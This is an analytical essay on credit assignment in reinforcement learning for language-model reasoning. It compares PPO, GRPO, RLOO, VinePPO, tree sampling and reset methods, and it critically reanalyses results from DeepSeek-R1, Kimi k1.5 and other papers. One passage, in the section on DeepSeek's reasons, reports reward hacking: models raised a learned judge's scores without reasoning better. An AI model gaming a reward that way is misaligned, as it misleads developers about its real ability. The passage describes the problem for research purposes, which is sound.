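The second argument is easier to test. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama-7B on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic with $\lambda$ set to 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the trainer rely more on the critic, and each reduction lowered the reward. Removing PPO's clipping did no harm, since clipping had been active less than 5% of the time.

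They then compared whole methods on the dialogue data and on TL;DR, a summarization dataset. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to a reference response.

| Method | Action | Baseline | TL;DR, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | token | critic, with GAE | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | token | critic, $\lambda = 1$ | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
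| REINFORCE | response | average of past rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | response | the other sample | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 samples | response | the other samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The paper's best-known claim is that REINFORCE-style training beats PPO by 3.2% to 20.3%. These are percentage points of win rate, and 20.3 is the gap between PPO and the vanilla policy gradient in the table's last column. (The smallest gap between those two methods in the table is 2.8, not 3.2.) But the vanilla policy gradient still treats each token as an action and trains a critic. It differs from PPO mainly in setting $\lambda$ to 1, so the gap measures the harm from relying on a critic's predictions, not the effect of treating the whole response as one action.

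The direct test compares REINFORCE with the vanilla policy gradient, and the gaps are 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of each gap is about 2 points, so even the largest could be due to chance. The algebra implies a small gap, since the two updates differ only in their baselines and in whether a token's update includes drift penalties on earlier tokens. Still, a second network that took every partial response as input gave no better a baseline than a single running average of past rewards. RLOO did better than both REINFORCE and the vanilla policy gradient, partly because it used more samples per prompt.

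PPO's win rate of 32.0 may not be a reliable measure of its quality. Its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the vanilla policy gradient, 47.2 for REINFORCE and about 60 for RLOO, so the methods in that column rank in the same order by win rate and by length. Either PPO's replies were so short that they deserved GPT-4's low ratings, or those ratings were partly biased toward longer responses.

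No method in the study produced responses averaging more than 105 tokens on this dialogue task, and every model started from supervised fine-tuning. Later trainers with better critics did well with $\lambda$ below 1, although the result about $\lambda$ might have been expected to grow stronger for long traces. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the outcome of a 50-token response reaches the first token with about 8% of its weight, and the outcome of a 5,000-token response reaches it with practically none. Ahmadian and colleagues note that they did not study rewards for partial responses.

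### Filtered fine-tuning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University argue in *RL in Name Only?* that the usual training of reasoning models is hardly reinforcement learning at all. They point out that the sequential model, as trainers use it, makes two structural assumptions, that the state is only the list of past actions and that the trainer spreads a single final reward evenly over all the tokens. Together, they say, these assumptions turn the Markov decision process into a contextual bandit and GRPO into a form of filtered fine-tuning.

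Filtered fine-tuning means sampling responses, checking them, and training the model to imitate the correct ones. Samineni and colleagues derive a version of it from GRPO by dropping the penalty for moving away from a reference model and assuming that no probability ratio reaches its clipping limit. With pass-or-fail rewards, all the correct responses to a prompt share one positive advantage $A^+$, and all the wrong ones share a negative advantage $A^-$. The update raises the log-probability of correct responses with weight $A^+$ and lowers that of wrong ones with weight $|A^-|$. Their version of fine-tuning replaces $A^+$ with +1 and $A^-$ with −1.

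The algebra is right, but it works equally well in the other direction. A weight of +1 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones is $2R - 1$, and for fresh samples

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2R-1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 2\,\nabla_\theta J$$

because the constant drops out on average, like any baseline. This is the policy gradient, doubled. Training only on correct responses is REINFORCE with a baseline of 0, training only against wrong ones is REINFORCE with a baseline of 1, and using both is REINFORCE with a baseline of 1/2 and twice the learning rate. (Dividing by length changes this a little. Discarding prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong changes only how much each prompt counts.)

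GRPO is therefore fine-tuning on filtered samples, which is reinforcement learning provided that the current model generated them. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning still differs because it uses a fixed set of examples from another source. Samineni and colleagues are right that neither method identifies which tokens mattered. They also suggest that such training may only refine abilities the base model already has. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the equivalence, which would also hold for a randomly initialized network learning a game.

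The experiments are more useful as a test of how much GRPO's particular weights matter. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and Countdown, where the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target.

| Model and task | GRPO | Correct and wrong responses | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9% | 55.7% | 51.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2% | 76.4% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
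| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7% | 37.9% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4% | 65.9% | 53.6% | 0.0% |

Almost every method works on GSM8K. On the larger Qwen3-8B, PPO scored 91.8%, GRPO 92.1%, and fine-tuning on both kinds of response 91.5%, so PPO's critic brought no benefit there. But GSM8K may be a poor test of differences between the methods. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a model built for mathematics, scored 0.07% before training and over 80% after training with any of the three. It presumably could already do the arithmetic and had to learn the required answer format, which hardly requires careful credit assignment.

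Other results are less uniform. GRPO led by 5.5 points on Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, well outside the sampling error for 1,000 problems. Samineni and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K and tested it on the harder MATH-500 problems. GRPO scored 34.0%, below the untrained model's 40.8%, while fine-tuning on both kinds of response reached 49.4%. They describe that difference as slight.

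The two zeros are informative because all three versions of fine-tuning have the same expected gradient, apart from the length and filtering details, but different variance. If a model solves 1% of problems, the wrong-only update uses 99 of every 100 responses and has very roughly 99 times the variance of the correct-only update. The higher variance hurt training on Countdown but not on GSM8K, even though the smaller model started near zero on both. This may again be because the model only had to find the right format on GSM8K.

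### Why traces get longer

Samineni and colleagues also use their analysis to explain why responses get longer during training. They argue that uniform credit, combined with GRPO's division by length, favors longer wrong answers. DeepSeek had presented the growth as a sign that its model was learning to reflect and check its work.

The evidence comes from training Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown. Under GRPO, and under fine-tuning on both correct and wrong responses, the model's wrong responses first got shorter and then much longer, while its correct ones grew only slightly. When it was trained on correct responses only, neither kind grew much. This pattern fits the explanation, but the comparison removes the wrong responses entirely. A cleaner test would have kept them and removed only the division by length.

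Some of the growth in response length in GRPO runs is probably an artifact of dividing by length, but large runs suggest that some of it is reasoning that helps solve the problem. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a training gradient with no division by length and still reports that responses became significantly longer, enough that Moonshot added a length penalty. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek's finished R1 model used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on easy competition problems and over 18,000 on the hardest. That measurement counted the tokens used to reach correct answers, so long failed attempts can't explain the difference.

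### One problem and one response at a time

In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (January 2026), Hu, Xie and colleagues applied the bandit idea directly by training models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on a single mathematics problem. In each round the model wrote one response, and the raw reward of 1 or 0 replaced the advantage. By the argument above, this is fine-tuning on correct responses only.

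Training on a single GSM8K problem, about a school nurse, raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's accuracy on that problem from about 10% to 100% in around 200 rounds. The same training raised its accuracy on the MATH test set from about 2% to 40%. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gained up to 50 points.

These numbers are weaker evidence of learned mathematics than they first appear. The answer to the nurse problem is 3, so a model can get a perfect training score by learning to write 3. Samineni and colleagues measured the same Llama model at 23.4% on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, before any training. The starting test score of 2% therefore suggests that the prompt or answer format was causing failures, and that much of the gain came from fixing this.

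Hu, Xie and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time, with five runs each. When they replaced the raw reward with GRPO's advantage, computed from four responses but applied only to the first, the curves became more erratic and test scores did not rise. Training on four responses per round halved the number of rounds to about 100 but doubled the total number of responses from 200 to 400. They conclude that advantage functions and numbers of samples matter less than other researchers claim, at least on problems of moderate difficulty.

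On problems the model initially solved less than 5% of the time, it still learned the answer, but its test accuracy then collapsed to below its starting level. In most cases, the collapse came around when training accuracy reached 100%. A likely reason is that a raw reward of 1 never stops reinforcing whatever the model writes, whereas GRPO's advantage becomes zero once every response in the group is correct, which stops the updates. With GRPO's advantage in place of the raw reward, two of the five Llama runs and three of the five Qwen runs avoided the collapse.

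Changing the rewards from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1 made training fail completely, though this shift would make no difference in an idealized bandit. The same change of baseline produced the zeros on Countdown. In both cases, almost every update pushed the model away from something it wrote, and very few pushed it toward anything good. A third model, OLMo, learned its training problems but got no better at anything else.

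All of these experiments treat the response as one action, and none compares this approach with a method that estimates values inside the response. They show that a very crude learning signal is enough to adapt a small model to an easy task. The task required little credit assignment because it used one prompt and responses of at most 1,024 tokens.

### DeepSeek's reasons

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known large run with uniform credit. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base using only reinforcement learning, with rewards set by rules that checked the answer and the format. Each training step used 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Responses were limited to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 for the last 2,200 of the 10,400 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without a critic or step rewards. A large enough run can therefore average out the variance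 of uniform credit on responses of this length.

DeepSeek first released the paper in January 2025. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* that September, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported. The supplement to the *Nature* version explains why DeepSeek chose GRPO over PPO. PPO uses a critic, which adds memory and compute because it is usually about as large as the model it evaluates. The critic also has to predict the final reward from a partial response, which is hard, especially in long traces, where the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start.

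This second reason confuses predicting how a particular trace will end with predicting the average result over all continuations, which is all a critic has to do. For a fair coin toss, the right prediction is 0.5, even though nobody can foresee the toss. If the model can recover from nearly anything it writes early on, the early text has little effect on its chances of success, and a critic that gives nearly the same value everywhere would be correct. That critic would barely help assign credit, though, and noisy outcomes make any critic slower to train. The reason therefore has some force, but only as an argument that small differences in value are slow to learn.

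According to the supplement, PPO's per-token penalty for drifting from the reference model tends to add up as the response grows, which may indirectly discourage long traces. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead of the reward. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps, because a reasoning model can move far from its starting point over thousands of training steps.

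DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on MATH problems. PPO did considerably worse with $\lambda = 0.95$ but came close with $\lambda = 1$. This matches what Ahmadian and colleagues had found on replies of a few dozen tokens, and in both cases relying on the critic's predictions hurt performance. DeepSeek concluded that PPO can do about as well as GRPO with careful tuning, but that GRPO is more practical.

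The supplement compares the two algorithms only on a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. Elsewhere in the supplement, DeepSeek reports that a model of this size kept failing to improve on the AIME, tended to repeat itself as responses grew, and could not make good use of long traces. The test is therefore weak evidence about critics in the setting where R1-Zero succeeded. Scientific American reports that training R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of the cost of the base model, so DeepSeek might have been able to afford a second run with a critic.

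DeepSeek gives three reasons why its attempts at step rewards failed. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned judge leads to *reward hacking*, in which the model finds ways to raise the judge's scores without reasoning better, so developers have to keep retraining the judge. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project, documents that these reasons date from the original report. DeepSeek adds that its failures don't prove the approach can't work.

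The third reason applies to learned judges in general. DeepSeek also avoided using them to score final answers to reasoning problems, and when it used them to train R1 on general conversation, it limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use led to reward hacking. A trainer could do without a learned judge by estimating the value of a reasoning step from sampled continuations whose final answers are checked by rule, but this takes more computation.

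DeepSeek had also tried tree search in the style of AlphaGo, breaking the response into parts and using a value model to guide the search. A text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, so DeepSeek capped the number the search could explore, which left it stuck in local optima. The value model was again the weak point, because the search could improve only as fast as the value model did, and DeepSeek found a fine-grained one hard to train.

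R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese, so when DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. A program can identify words in the wrong language, and DeepSeek could have penalized those words directly. Instead, it added the proportion to the final reward, which means each word in the wrong language lowered the reward for every token in the response. This was simpler and it worked, though accuracy fell slightly, which DeepSeek attributes to the language reward itself.

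The paper's formula for GRPO strictly treats the response as one action, with one importance ratio for the full response and no division by length, unlike the usual version. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, the clipping parameter $\varepsilon$ was 10, so the upper limit on a ratio was 11. If every token became 0.1% more likely, a full-response ratio would pass that limit after about 2,400 tokens. But DeepSeek warns that a low $\varepsilon$ cuts off the gradient for many tokens, which suggests that the software computed a ratio for each token and that the formula is shorthand.

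### Kimi's case for useful mistakes

Moonshot's report on Kimi k1.5, published in the same month as DeepSeek's, describes a similar choice. Moonshot trained the model without a critic, step rewards or tree search, using a context of up to 128,000 tokens, and it scored 77.5% on the 2024 AIME. *Kimi k1.5* supports dropping the critic by citing Ahmadian and colleagues, whose experiments used responses about a thousand times shorter than that limit.

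Kimi's loss gives each token of a response the same coefficient,

$$R - \bar R - \tau \log w$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward for the prompt, $w$ is the full-response ratio between the current model and the one that wrote the samples, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty on drift. Moonshot does not multiply by an importance ratio. At the best policy for its penalized objective, the coefficient would be zero for every response, whichever model wrote it, if the exact normalizing constant replaced $\bar R$. The term in $\log w$ is a whole-response counterpart of the penalty in Bai and colleagues' method.

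Moonshot left out the critic partly to save compute and partly because it hypothesized that even a perfect critic would be harmful. Suppose a model can continue a partial trace with a step that leads straight to the answer or with one that contains an error. A perfect critic would give the erroneous step a lower value, and training would discourage it. But Moonshot considers exploring such steps "extremely valuable for training the model to generate long CoT". If the reward depends only on the final answer, a trace that goes wrong and recovers gets full credit, so the model can learn to use trial and error.

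In the earlier trace with a mistake and a correction, uniform credit reinforces the mistake, as Moonshot says. Averaged over many traces, though, uniform credit discourages the mistake, because the mistake's average credit equals its exact advantage, −0.3. Kimi's algorithm therefore discourages errors as much as a perfect critic would on average, but with more noise.

A perfect critic also gives credit for recovery. Suppose the model corrects the mistake 20% of the time, and its chance of success is 0.9 if it does and 0.025 if it doesn't. These average to 0.2, the value after the mistake in the earlier example. The critic assigns +0.7 to correcting and −0.175 to not correcting. With a baseline of 0.5, uniform credit averages +0.4 and −0.475. The difference is 0.875 either way, so the expected push toward correcting is the same, but the critic's credit doesn't depend on luck later in the response.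 *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* shows a learned value function doing roughly this on a real trace, penalizing only the mistake and rewarding the steps that correct it.

A perfect critic can assign a positive advantage to a false start. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time overall but 30% of the time after a particular false start, that false start has an advantage of +0.2. If trial and error is a good strategy for the model, the critic's values already reflect that.

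Part of Moonshot's concern still holds. A model learns to recover from mistakes only on traces that contain them. If training reduces a certain mistake from 20% of attempts to 1%, the model gets a twentieth as much practice at correcting it. Accurate credit might remove mistakes sooner, and the model might then not learn to check its work before it meets harder problems that require checking. Moonshot says its goal is to solve new problems well, and that high training accuracy is secondary. That is a reasonable argument for preserving exploration, but noisy credit is an odd way to preserve it. A trainer could instead choose harder problems or start some responses from a flawed partial trace. Moonshot's report presents the argument as a hypothesis and includes no run with a value network for comparison.

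### What large runs use now

Some projects that tried to reproduce R1 kept the critic. A table in the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists PPO for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, TinyZero and Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zero, and GRPO for Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview. The projects used different base models and, where the table gives a figure, between 8,000 and 129,000 training problems, so the table doesn't show which algorithm is better. It does show that PPO still worked on a 32-billion-parameter model when the only reward was for a correct answer.

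Developers that publish their training recipes still commonly assign a single advantage to each response. Qwen's GSPO, for example, calculates the advantage the same way as GRPO. These recipes come mostly from Chinese companies with open-weight models and may not be typical of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

DeepSeek's V4 models use GRPO for only part of their training. According to the model card, DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models for different domains, using supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, and then combines their abilities in one model by on-policy distillation. If this distillation works like the version Fu and colleagues studied, with the specialists as teachers scoring every token, the final model learns from a much denser signal than GRPO's outcome rewards, which give every token in a response equal credit.

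DeepSeek already had evidence that dense training signals are efficient once a good teacher exists. In the R1 work, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, and the model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. The same base model scored 72.6% when trained to imitate R1's written solutions token by token. R1's solutions contained information that the student's own outcomes did not, so the comparison doesn't by itself favor treating a response as a sequence of actions over treating it as one action. It does suggest that a developer may care less about inefficient credit assignment if it happens only once, when training the teacher.

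Agents pose the strongest challenge to the single-action recipe because their responses include many tool calls. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a system that splits a task into subproblems and runs agents on them in parallel, which makes it unclear what counts as the "whole response". *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, argues that one score per episode becomes less informative as episodes lengthen. If an agent makes one bad tool call on its third turn and then takes dozens of correct actions, uniform credit penalizes the correct actions as much as the bad call.

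## Training experiments that restart from the middle of a trace

To judge how well a half-written response is going, a trainer can return to that point and let the model finish it several times. This is called a reset, and it replaces a critic's prediction with a measurement. Researchers report clear gains from resets on short mathematical traces. However, most of their experiments also sample more text than the single-action methods they outperform, and few test those methods with the same amount of sampling.

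### What a reset costs

Most physical environments can't be returned exactly to an earlier state. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues point out in *VinePPO* (2025) that even Gym, a standard programming interface for simulated environments, only allows restarts from the beginning. With text, the trainer only has to feed the prefix back into the model to restore the state, apart from small numerical differences that arise when the software reprocesses the prefix.

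To estimate the value of a prefix $s$, the trainer samples $K$ continuations and averages their rewards:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

Here $p$ is the true probability of success from $s$. With $K = 9$ and $p = 0.5$, the standard error is 0.167, so nine continuations will commonly include three to six successes. A step's advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is 0.24 if both true values are near 0.5.

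That noise is large compared with the advantages. On a problem the model solves half the time, the squared step advantages in a trace add up to 0.25 on average, so the typical advantage is 0.18 if the trace has eight steps and 0.05 if it has a hundred. Dividing a trace into smaller steps shrinks the advantages but not the error in each estimate. The noise disappears once the outcome is settled, because all the continuations then agree.

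Continuations also take a lot of tokens. If a response of $T$ tokens has $S$ equal steps, and the trainer samples $K$ continuations from the start of each, the extra text comes to about

$$K\,T\,\frac{S+1}{2}$$

tokens, assuming that continuations are about as long as the text they replace. With $K = 9$ and eight steps, that is 40.5 times the length of the original response. A 5,000-token trace with 50-token steps would need about 2.3 million extra tokens. For steps of a fixed size, the cost grows with the square of the length.

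### VinePPO

VinePPO (2024, published at ICML 2025) keeps PPO's training procedure but replaces the critic with continuations. The model writes eight responses to each problem. The software splits them into steps at line breaks, and also at punctuation for harder problems. It then samples nine continuations from each boundary and gives every token in a step the same advantage. The trainer uses the continuations only to estimate values, then discards them.

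In one of the paper's examples, the model must find $a/b$, given that $(2-7i)(a+bi)$ is purely imaginary. In the first step, the model says it will expand the product, which leaves its chance of success at 0.4. In the second step, it expands the product correctly, and the chance rises to 1.0. The remaining three steps have an advantage of zero because the model always finishes correctly from there. Uniform credit with a baseline of 0.4 would give all five steps +0.6, including the first.

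Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. Both models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the same datasets. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | GSM8K, 1.1B | MATH, 1.1B | GSM8K, 7B | MATH, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.3% | 15.5% | 69.6% | 32.8% |
| GRPO | 44.6% | 17.8% | 74.8% | 36.4% |
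| RLOO | 44.5% | 17.3% | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| PPO | 50.1% | 18.1% | 78.9% | 42.8% |
| VinePPO | 53.4% | 23.0% | 80.1% | 46.0% |

PPO beat both critic-free methods in every column, so even an inaccurate critic was useful here. VinePPO scored 1.2 to 4.9 points higher than PPO, and it reached higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy.

Every method trained on 64 responses per problem, but VinePPO also sampled continuations on top of those. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, cite an average of about eight steps for MATH. By the estimate above, VinePPO therefore sampled roughly 40 extra tokens for each token it trained on. The comparison does not include GRPO or RLOO with that much sampling. It would have taken them somewhat more compute, because they would also have had to compute gradients for any extra responses they trained on.

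Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the methods by time instead. On MATH, an average training step for the small model took 380 seconds with VinePPO and 80 with PPO. For the large model, it took 583 seconds with VinePPO and 312 with PPO. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy about 3 times faster on the small model, with 9 times fewer steps, and 1.51 times faster on the large one, with 2.8 times fewer steps. (For the small model, 9 times fewer steps at the average step times would make VinePPO only 1.9 times faster, so the early steps may have been quicker than average.) Comparing by time is fairer than comparing by number of responses, and VinePPO still does better, though by less on the larger model.

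The small model's accuracy on MATH rose with the number of continuations per boundary, from 19.9% with one to 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. Even one continuation was enough to beat PPO, although estimates from single continuations can be noisy. At a value of 0.5, the difference between two single outcomes has a variance of 0.5, twice that of uniform credit. But once a trace is certain to succeed or fail, VinePPO's estimated advantage is exactly zero, while uniform credit still raises or lowers the probability of every remaining token.

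To test the critic, the researchers estimated the value of each step from 256 continuations, which gives a standard error of at most 0.03, and compared the estimates used in training with these values. For the 7B model on MATH, the average error was 0.03 for VinePPO, 0.11 for the critic, and 0.15 for GRPO's baseline, which is a single number for the whole response. VinePPO's errors shrank toward the end of a trace, while the critic's grew as the text became more varied and less like the critic's training data.

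The researchers also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and tested whether the critic could identify the one with the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than chance. Yet it scored well on a standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in values. A critic can do this by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between next steps on the same problem.

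The PPO and VinePPO runs differ in how they compute advantages as well as in how they estimate values, although the researchers say that only the value estimation differs. PPO worked best with $\lambda = 1$, so luck later in a response still affected every token's advantage. VinePPO's step advantages remove that effect. Its gain therefore comes both from more accurate values and from computing advantages in a way that PPO's critic was not accurate enough to support.

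### Larger segments

The easiest way to reduce the computation is to measure the value at fewer points. Guo and colleagues divide a response into segments that need not correspond to steps of reasoning. They start a new segment each time the model has produced five tokens that it gave a probability below 0.9. Between these tokens, the next token is nearly certain, so the value can't change much.

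On GSM8K, RhoMath 1.1B reached 56.7% with this method, compared with 53.4% for VinePPO and 45.7% for the researchers' own GRPO run. Sampling also took less time than with VinePPO. On MATH, the 7B model did about as well as with VinePPO while using far fewer measuring points.

Some of the segment method's gain over GRPO comes from its rule of updating only low-probability tokens, which can also be used with uniform credit. Adding the rule to GRPO raised accuracy from 45.7% to 53.6%, while removing it from the segment method lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 55.0%. Resets were therefore worth 9.3 points without the rule but only 3.1 with it. Much of their benefit on this task seems to have come from not updating tokens that made no difference, which a trainer can do without resets.

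Segments of two low-probability tokens did slightly better than segments of five, and segments of a hundred did much worse. Most GSM8K answers probably contain fewer than a hundred such tokens, so that last setting is close to uniform credit. Total sampling was again unequal, because smaller segments mean more points to continue from. Still, the small difference between two and five suggests that estimating a value at every token would be a waste.

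### Trees

A tree-shaped sampler trains on its continuations, which VinePPO and the segment method discard. In the version that Guo and colleagues designed for longer traces, the model writes six opening segments of 600 tokens, continues each in six ways for another 600 tokens, and finishes each of those in six ways, producing 216 complete responses. If the last segment is also 600 tokens long, the model generates only as many tokens as it would for 86 separate responses, because the 216 responses share their beginnings.

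A segment's value is the average reward of the responses that contain it, and its advantage is that value minus the average value of its siblings. An opening segment has 36 such responses, while a final segment has only one. Dividing the samples this way is sensible because the outcome is usually most uncertain at the start. But 216 responses to one problem are too many for a single update, so the trainer spreads them over eight iterations, and some are out of date by the time they are used.

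The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on MATH, limiting responses to 2,000 tokens at first and 4,000 later. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 at different length limits.

| Length limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4K | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32K | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

When the token limit is high enough for responses to finish, the tree method's lead over GRPO falls from 11.6 points to 0.8. On the 2024 AIME, the two methods tied at 33.3% with the 32K limit. The model mainly learned to reach the answer in fewer tokens. This is useful and plausibly results from better credit assignment, since uniform credit also rewards the detours in a correct response, but it is weak evidence that the model can solve harder problems.

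The training curves compare the methods at equal time on one GPU, not at equal numbers of tokens. According to the listed settings, the tree run also updated only low-probability tokens, while the GRPO run updated all of them. Updating only low-probability tokens by itself raised GRPO's GSM8K score by 7.9 points, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tree.

*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to equal sampling. Its method starts with six complete responses to a problem. In each response, it finds the two tokens with the highest uncertainty and generates two new continuations from each token, for a total of 30 responses. Common branching points include "But", "Since" and "wait". A branch takes about half as many tokens as a complete response on average, so the 30 responses should take about as many tokens as 18 separate ones. In a sampling test,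 the 30 responses took 22,268 tokens and included at least one correct answer for 56.9% of problems, compared with 52.4% for 16 separate responses, which took 19,858 tokens. Branching at random points gave 54.8%.

Each step gets credit for how much its value exceeds the average for the problem, plus how much it exceeds the value of the step it branched from. The trainer divides this sum by the square root of the number of responses that share the step, so that shared beginnings don't dominate the update. Only the second term is a step advantage in the usual sense, and leaving it out lowered the average score by 1.3 points.

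Across six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 41.6% after training on 16 separate responses per problem and 44.5% after training on trees. The gains on two other models were 2.1 and 1.3 points. But the tree runs trained on 30 responses per problem instead of 16, so their updates used more compute, even though generation used about the same amount. When Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 responses from each tree, the average fell by 3.2 points, to slightly below the average for separate responses.

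That ablation suggests that the trees helped mainly by providing more training examples for the same amount of generated text, and that step-level credit added little by itself. The ablation may slightly understate the method's benefit, because 16 responses from one tree overlap and so vary less than 16 separate ones. Sampling the trees also took about twice as long, because the branches can't start until the first responses are finished.

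*Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) instead branches at the end of the reasoning, sampling several final answers for each trace. It evaluates each trace as a whole, so it doesn't separate good steps from bad ones, but the extra sampling should take little compute when answers are much shorter than traces. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues still described tree search during training as a largely open research area.

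### Going back to the mistake

All of these methods use samples on points where nothing important happened. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), mainly at Meta, look for the point where a failed response went wrong and sample only from there.

For each problem, the trainer samples responses until one fails. It sets the failed response aside and collects four others from the prompt as a normal GRPO group. It then samples four continuations from some step of the failed response as a second group. The trainer computes GRPO advantages separately for each group, and in the second group it trains only on the new text.

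In *random-reset policy optimization* (RRPO), the trainer picks the restart step at random. In *self-reset policy optimization* (SRPO), the model reads its own failed response, is told that the answer is wrong, and identifies the first faulty step. The trainer then restarts the response just before that step, without using an outside judge to score the steps.

Every token in a continuation still gets the same credit. These methods use the sequential model to decide where to start, then treat the rest of the response as one action whose prompt includes some earlier reasoning. This needs far fewer samples than estimating the value of every step, but it gives no credit or blame to the steps before the reset.

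The paper's theorem concerns an idealized version of the two methods. It calls a state *improvable* if some available action has an advantage of at least $\tau$, and writes $p$ for the share of states in the model's own responses that are improvable. An idealized learner either samples from random states or asks a perfect oracle which ones are improvable and samples only from those. The theorem then compares what one update can guarantee, for responses of $H$ steps with rewards of at most $R_{\max}$ per step:

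| | Random states | Improvable states only |
|---|---|---|
| Samples needed | $N_0/(\tau^2p^2)$ | $N_0/\tau^2$ |
| Guaranteed improvement | $\tau^2p^2/(8HR_{\max})$ | $\tau^2p/(16HR_{\max})$ |

If a fraction $p$ of states is improvable, the oracle reduces the number of samples the learner needs by a factor of $1/p^2$ and increases the guaranteed improvement by a factor of $1/(2p)$. For example, if one state in ten is improvable, the learner needs a hundredth of the samples and the guaranteed improvement is five times as large.

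Focusing on improvable states saves samples because the other states dilute the average gain. Averaged over all states, the available gain may be only $\tau p$, which takes about $1/(\tau p)^2$ samples to detect. Among improvable states, the average gain is at least $\tau$, with the same noise. The extra improvement arises because an update that leaves all other states alone changes less of the model's behavior, so the learner can safely take a larger step. The paper also constructs a problem in which the averaging method it analyzes needs the extra factor of $1/p^2$ in samples.

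It is less clear that $p$ is small in language models. An action here is a whole reasoning step, up to 256 tokens long in the experiments. For nearly any prefix that hasn't already settled on success, some such step would raise the chance of success a lot, even if the model rarely writes it. Taken literally, then, most states on a hard problem are improvable, and the oracle's advantage mostly disappears. $N_0$ is also proportional to the number of possible actions, which is enormous for steps this long. The theorem is better read as an argument for focusing on improvable states than as a prediction of how much this will help.

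Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. SRPO scored highest on seven benchmarks with Qwen and six with OLMo. The researchers describe RRPO as comparable to GRPO. The table shows some of the results, with standard deviations over three runs. "Segment tree" is Guo and colleagues' tree method.

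| Model and benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | Segment tree | RRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, olympiad problems | 26.0 | 25.0 ± 1.5 | 25.1 ± 1.1 | 25.7 ± 0.9 | 25.5 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 ± 16.7 | 66.7 ± 0.9 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 80.6 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen, physics | 26.6 | 26.9 ± 6.8 | 24.5 ± 1.1 | 39.8 ± 13.0 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |
| OLMo, CommonsenseQA | 72.2 | 72.3 ± 0.6 | 73.8 ± 0.3 | 56.9 ± 25.7 | 74.8 ± 1.0 |
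| OLMo, physics | 45.4 | 42.3 ± 5.4 | 47.1 ± 1.6 | 33.9 ± 12.1 | 54.5 ± 2.0 |

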